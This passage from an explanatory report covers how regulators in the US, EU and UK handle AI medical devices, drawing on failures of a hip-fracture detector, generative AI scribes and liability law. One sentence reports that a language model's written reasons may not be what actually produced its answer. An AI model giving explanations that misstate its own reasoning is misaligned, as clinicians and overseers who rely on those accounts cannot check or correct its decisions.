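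FDA guidance allows these changes to differ between hospitals. The maker of a hip-fracture detector could therefore ask in advance for permission to reset the operating point at each site, using perhaps 200 confirmed local fractures, as long as sensitivity stayed above 95% on separate cases. The Adelaide model needed this kind of repair at Stanford. But the plans are optional, and a manufacturer that doesn't expect the problem won't write one for it.

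Retraining is harder to approve in advance, because a new version can match the old one's score but miss different patients. A good plan would compare the two versions case by case and limit how many previously correct cases the new one may get wrong. A model that kept learning after installation would need this check after every update. As of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any such device, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate.

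### Software outside the FDA's rules

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must work with ordinary medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

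An image model can never qualify. A model that reads patient records might, but if it is end-to-end it fits the last condition poorly, because nobody can give the basis for a risk score of 0.7 beyond listing the model's inputs. A language model can write out reasons, but Gu and colleagues' tests suggest that those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It now generally does not regulate software that gives a single recommendation when only one option makes medical sense, if the software meets the other conditions. In response to a later request for comments, the American Hospital Association said it wants the agency to make this flexibility permanent. That would help hospitals adopt tools faster, but it would also leave more of the testing to them, even though a clinician who sees only one recommendation has less to compare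 it with.

Other products avoid review because of how their makers describe them. MedTech Dive cites Dexcom, which has used generative AI since 2024 to turn readings from its over-the-counter glucose sensors into personalised wellness recommendations. The company said this didn't need a premarket submission. General-purpose chatbots also currently fall outside the FDA's oversight, even though many people ask them about symptoms.

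### The FDA's questions about generative AI

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The agency is still working out how to assess generative devices, and on 18 August it announced a discussion paper and invited comments (FDA, 2026). The agency's page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

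In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes the paper's 26 questions and the ideas behind them. The FDA would place each function on a grid. One axis measures how much the software does by itself, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. The other measures how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. A chatbot that explains how an inhaler works would sit low on both. If it told a patient with severe asthma to wait two days for an appointment, it would be directing an action with potentially fatal consequences. According to the paper, adding "talk to your doctor" to such advice doesn't make it less directive.

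The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence that borrows from how doctors qualify. Manufacturers would first run the device on reusable test sets (benchmarks) that cover clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and performance on unfamiliar cases. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as by running the device on stored patient data, running it silently in a clinic, having actors play patients, or conducting a prospective study.

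The analogy with doctors is the weakest part of the proposal. A model that does well on one task may do badly on others, as ChatGPT Health's results on strokes and asthma showed, so passing a benchmark would be much weaker evidence of a model's competence than passing a board examination is of a radiologist's. The second stage matters more, and silent running in particular would expose problems the model has with a new hospital's equipment and patients.

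MedTech Dive reports that the FDA chose benchmarks partly because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. Lenz points out that a manufacturer should derive its pass mark from the product's design requirements before testing, but that the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose output varies. Improving the benchmark won't supply this missing specification.

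The paper also discusses whether the FDA should sometimes accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might periodically rerun benchmarks or have clinicians review samples of real outputs. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows a similar trade for some devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. The FDA is already trying a similar approach in a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

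Whether the trade protects patients depends on how the manufacturer measures failures. Reviewing a random sample of outputs would give a failure rate, but waiting for complaints would not, because staff notice few of a model's errors and report even fewer.

### What the replies asked for

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) summarises the comment from ATA Action, the telehealth industry's lobbying group. ATA Action supports the grid but wants the FDA to compare each device with the care a patient would actually get. In many rural areas, that means months of waiting or no care at all.

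A model's performance should be measured just as carefully when the alternative is poor care or none. If a clinic has nobody to read X-rays, a model that finds 75% of fractures is much better than nothing. But the clinic needs to know that the figure is 75% and not 95%, or it will send patients home with undetected fractures.

In its reply, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, worries that the grid could become a new classification system without any change in the law. If a small difference in position on the grid brought a much heavier burden, companies might design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. The Chamber wants worked examples that count both the harm of sending healthy people to hospital and the harm of keeping sick people at home.

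It also criticises the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It favours testing specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and reporting where the system is reliable and where it isn't. This approach fits the evidence from constructed cases better than the FDA's wording does, though a company could still choose the tasks on which its product does well.

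Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, because the agency regulates products and not medical practice. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes an earlier disagreement about whether existing rules were enough. The device industry group AdvaMed argues that they are, while the American College of Radiology wants the FDA to update its routes to market.

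The next documents should come in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The FDA's top priorities include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on the lifecycle of AI devices, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The January 2025 draft of the lifecycle guidance asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, report results for subgroups and plan for monitoring. RAPS reports that two industry groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), asked for a comprehensive revision. If the final version keeps the subgroup analyses, they will probably help buyers of today's image models more than anything in the generative AI guidance.

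### Two laws in the European Union

In the EU, a medical device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa, or a higher class if a mistake could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent certification organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence. That evidence includes a clinical evaluation, which can often use stored cases and published data without a randomised trial. The manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data after launch.

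The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes medical devices that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers must use training and test data that reflect the people and settings the product is intended for. They must declare its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The Act also requires human oversight, and the overseers should understand automation bias. Hospitals must monitor the system in use and tell the manufacturer about risks.

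A network that goes straight from image to diagnosis can meet all of these requirements. The manufacturer has to document the design and its general logic, but the network doesn't have to produce intermediate results that a tester could check. The Act also has its own version of the American change plan. If the manufacturer specifies a future change at the first assessment, making that change later doesn't require a new assessment.

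The high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The Act's high-risk duties might also stop applying directly to medical devices, under a revision of the medical device law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. The Commission could add similar requirements to the device rules later. Manufacturers would then deal with one set of rules instead of two, which is a sensible aim. For hospitals, it matters a lot whether those requirements include the duty to report performance by group.

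### The Airlock and the scribes

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still works mainly from device regulations made in 2002, and Great Britain accepts many products with a CE mark. Great Britain has had stricter rules on post-market surveillance since June 2025. The English health service has two safety standards for health software, one for manufacturers and one for the organisations that install it. Each requires a clinical safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given place.

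*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) examined how to build such a case for a trained model. The team took a six-stage method from the University of York and discussed it with two manufacturers. The method sets safety requirements for the learned component as a whole and includes at least one check of each requirement, so it doesn't depend on the component having testable parts.

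Both manufacturers judged safety mainly from how often the model's yes-or-no output was right. Laher and colleagues warn that such figures can be misleading if they don't account for differences between types of patient. One manufacturer required its model to miss no extreme events, such as deaths, but no finite test can demonstrate that a model will never miss one. The other, which made a breast-screening product, ran its model at every new site and calibrated it on local data if necessary.

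The MHRA's AI Airlock, which began in 2024, lets manufacturers and regulators work through such problems on real products before the agency settles its rules. The pilot included a tool from Philips that drafts the concluding section of radiology reports, and a system from Newton's Tree that monitors AI products across hospitals for declining performance. A second phase, announced in October 2025, added seven technologies, including AI for clinical notes. Taking part doesn't mean that a product is approved. Regulators can learn from the programme which evidence is practical to collect, but it covers too few products to protect patients more widely.

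Scribes can fall outside these rules. In August 2026, 27 were in use in England and none was regulated as a medical device, The Next Web reports. Yet under the health service's own guidance of April 2025, scribes that summarise with generative AI were likely to count as devices. Whether a product is legally a device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis has a medical purpose, while one that only summarises a conversation may not. But a summary can do as much harm. In one case that Healthwatch England collected, a scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

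Even if an AI scribe isn't a medical device, hospitals still need a safety case for it, and doctors remain responsible for the notes they sign. But no outside body checks the scribe's error rates before it goes on sale.

### Would the rules have caught the hip-fracture failures?

The Adelaide hip fracture model's threshold worked in Adelaide but missed a quarter of fractures at Stanford. The US clearance process might have revealed this problem, because the FDA usually expects test data from American hospitals, but that would depend on the performance required to pass. Qure.ai chose an AUC above 0.95 as the criterion for its chest X-ray product. The hip model would have met that criterion despite the missed fractures, because its AUC at Stanford was 0.980.

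A model could meet a minimum sensitivity requirement overall and still perform poorly at one hospital. Suppose a company tests a model at four hospitals with equal numbers of fractures, and it finds 95% of them at three hospitals and 75% at the fourth. The pooled figure is 90%, which looks acceptable. A reviewer would need the results for each hospital, with enough fractures at each to tell 75% from 95%. Even those results would not establish how well the model works at a fifth hospital with different equipment.

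European rules have the same weakness. The AI Act will require data that reflect the intended setting, but a certificate covers the whole EU, and no manufacturer can test in every hospital. Post-market follow-up could reveal the problem later if hospitals checked enough diagnoses. The British safety case is slightly better because the hospital has to consider what could go wrong on its own premises. It could do so with a local accuracy test, as the breast-screening company did, but the standard doesn't specifically require one.

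A failing subgroup would be easier to catch if someone had already named it. The American special controls mention associated diseases, which could cover Paget's disease in hip X-rays, and a careful reviewer of a pneumothorax detector might ask for separate results for patients without a chest tube. But the Adelaide test set had only six hips with abnormal bones, so the manufacturer would have had to deliberately collect more. European and British reviewers could ask for the same kind of results, but they would face the same shortage of cases.

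None of the three systems specifically requires manufacturers to look for groups that nobody has thought of. Regulators could ask for this with little extra work by requiring an expert to review every error in the test and submit the findings. In Adelaide, reviewing the errors meant reading ten X-rays, and that was enough to raise concern about the model's performance on abnormal bones.

### A check on each patient

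Critics of regulation fear that filling these gaps with new mandates would delay useful products. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, makes the most detailed case. It accepts that devices can do well in tests and then fail on real patients, but argues that independent certification is a poor answer. A certifier would need images covering many diseases and scanner models, and experts to label them. The cost would fall hardest on rural hospitals, and the result would describe an average patient at one moment.

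The institute also argues that balancing the training data by race, age and sex isn't enough, because images from a diverse group of patients can still look very similar. A patient with an unusual scan would be at risk even if the data included plenty of people of the same age and sex. The hip and pneumothorax studies support this, since neither study's subgroup was demographic.

Paragon's alternative is Digital Similarity Analysis. Before the device reads a patient's image, a separate program would compare that image with the ones used to train and test the device. If the image was an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the device, get the result checked another way, or give it less weight. The program would be voluntary, and manufacturers would not have to publish their training data.

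If the images at Stanford differed enough to shift the model's scores, such a similarity check might have marked most of them as outliers on the first day, before anyone had confirmed a diagnosis. The hospital would then have known that it had a problem, but would still have needed confirmed fractures to set a new threshold. A program that ignored differences between scanners would raise fewer alarms but miss this failure.

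The check would probably do little for untreated pneumothorax. The training data contained huge numbers of X-rays without a chest tube, mostly from patients with no pneumothorax, so the check would not flag an untreated patient's X-ray even though the model would do badly on it. Similarity is also a matter of degree, so the check needs its own threshold and its own test at each hospital. It resembles the novelty detectors that the National Academies describe as never perfect, and it seems worth trying alongside local testing, not as a replacement for it.

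In another paper, Paragon Health Institute argues more convincingly that surveillance won't be widely implemented if it is too expensive or burdensome, and that it should concentrate on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. A small hospital can't check 1,430 hips for every product it buys. Unclear rules also cause delay. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to unregulated products until the FDA explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

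### Developers or doctors

If local checks are necessary, somebody has to do them and pay for them. In October 2026, US provider groups urged the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

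Hospitals had made a similar argument about AI devices in general the year before. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, wrote to the FDA when the agency asked how to measure AI devices in use. MedTech Dive summarises that letter and more than 100 other comments. The association says hospitals struggle to find flaws in AI systems because many are "black boxes", and some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI at all. It wants the FDA to require vendors to do anything from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. The American College of Surgeons also thinks vendors should do the monitoring.

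Manufacturers replied that existing rules are enough. AdvaMed said that quality regulations already provide robust ways to validate a design and follow it after sale, and that duplicating them could harm both safety and innovation. MDMA argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may carry less risk and may not need monitoring. MDMA's argument is wrong for failures caused by changes in images and patients. The hip-fracture model was locked when its sensitivity fell at Stanford, and so was Google's mammography model when it raised too many alarms in London.

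Developers have a better argument when they say that hospitals control much of how the software is used. A hospital chooses its scanners, decides who reads the images that the software doesn't flag, and usually learns the patient's final diagnosis. The manufacturer may know none of this. The Chamber of Commerce similarly asks the FDA to consider any review by a qualified person before anyone acts on an output. It is uncertain how much this review reduces the risk, because clinicians in experiments often followed wrong advice. A company therefore shouldn't assume that clinicians will catch its errors.

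Hospitals and the manufacturer need to share the testing, because only hospitals have the confirmed diagnoses and only the manufacturer can combine results from many hospitals and repair the model. A reasonable division would be for the manufacturer to design the test, pay for it and publish the results, while each hospital supplies a random sample of confirmed cases. The breast-screening company in Laher and colleagues' review worked roughly this way, so the arrangement is at least feasible for a product with a modest number of sites.

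The FDA hasn't decided how to divide monitoring of generative AI-enabled medical devices among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has asked for public feedback on the question. RAPS reports that the FDA's advisers disagreed at an earlier meeting, and some doubted that the agency should be involved at all.

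When a product is built on another company's language model, it may be unclear which company is responsible for it. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for the agency to consult. But the company selling the medical device would still have to demonstrate its safety and effectiveness, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). That keeps one company clearly responsible, even for changes to the model that it may not be able to see. Its contract with the supplier should therefore at least guarantee notice of every new version.

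Patients who wrote to the FDA were more concerned with what monitoring covers than with who does it. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient group, pointed out that an AI error may lead to extra visits, extra tests or confusion about a changed care plan. Accuracy figures don't measure these effects.

### Who pays after an injury

In the US, an injured patient can sue the clinician or hospital for negligence and the manufacturer for a defective product. Few such cases involving trained models have reached a judgment, so lawyers mostly reason from cases about older technology. A radiologist who accepts a model's wrong "no fracture" result may be liable if a reasonable colleague would have seen the break, and may also be liable for overruling a correct result. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls this a "no-win" position, because physicians are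 responsible for decisions based on software they may not fully understand.

Anti-discrimination law adds to their concern. In 2024, the US health department finalised a rule against discrimination through tools such as clinical algorithms. Hospitals and insurers that take federal money, as well as clinicians, must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce such discrimination. The rule generally places no such duty on the company that built the algorithm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, was right about that, but his objection, quoted in Law360, that "you, solely the clinician, are liable now" is an overstatement because the rule also covers hospitals and insurers.

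Suing the manufacturer is also difficult, because the patient usually has to identify a defect, often by describing a safer design that the company could have used. In a staged product, an expert might show that the program traced an artery wrongly, but an end-to-end network has no such separate step to examine. The expert could say that a lower threshold would have caught the fracture, but the company could reply that it would also have raised many more false alarms, as a lower threshold did at Stanford.

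A manufacturer's liability also depends on how the FDA authorized its device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval blocks most state-law claims against a device's manufacturer. An earlier ruling, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), left most such claims open for devices with 510(k) clearance. Most AI devices have this clearance, so their manufacturers usually can't use the FDA's decision to block these claims. If the FDA required full premarket approval for generative products, patients might have better evidence about them before use but less ability to sue if harmed.

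The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for patients to prove their case. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect, or its connection with the injury, if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. The Commission has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped with negligence claims. British law is less clear, because lawyers disagree about whether the main statute on defective products, passed in 1987, covers software supplied without a physical product.

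The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence, but only evidence they still have. If an AI scribe records an allergy that no one mentioned and the company has deleted the recording, the patient's lawyer will have only the incorrect note, the transcript if anyone kept it, and the patient's and clinician's memories of the conversation.
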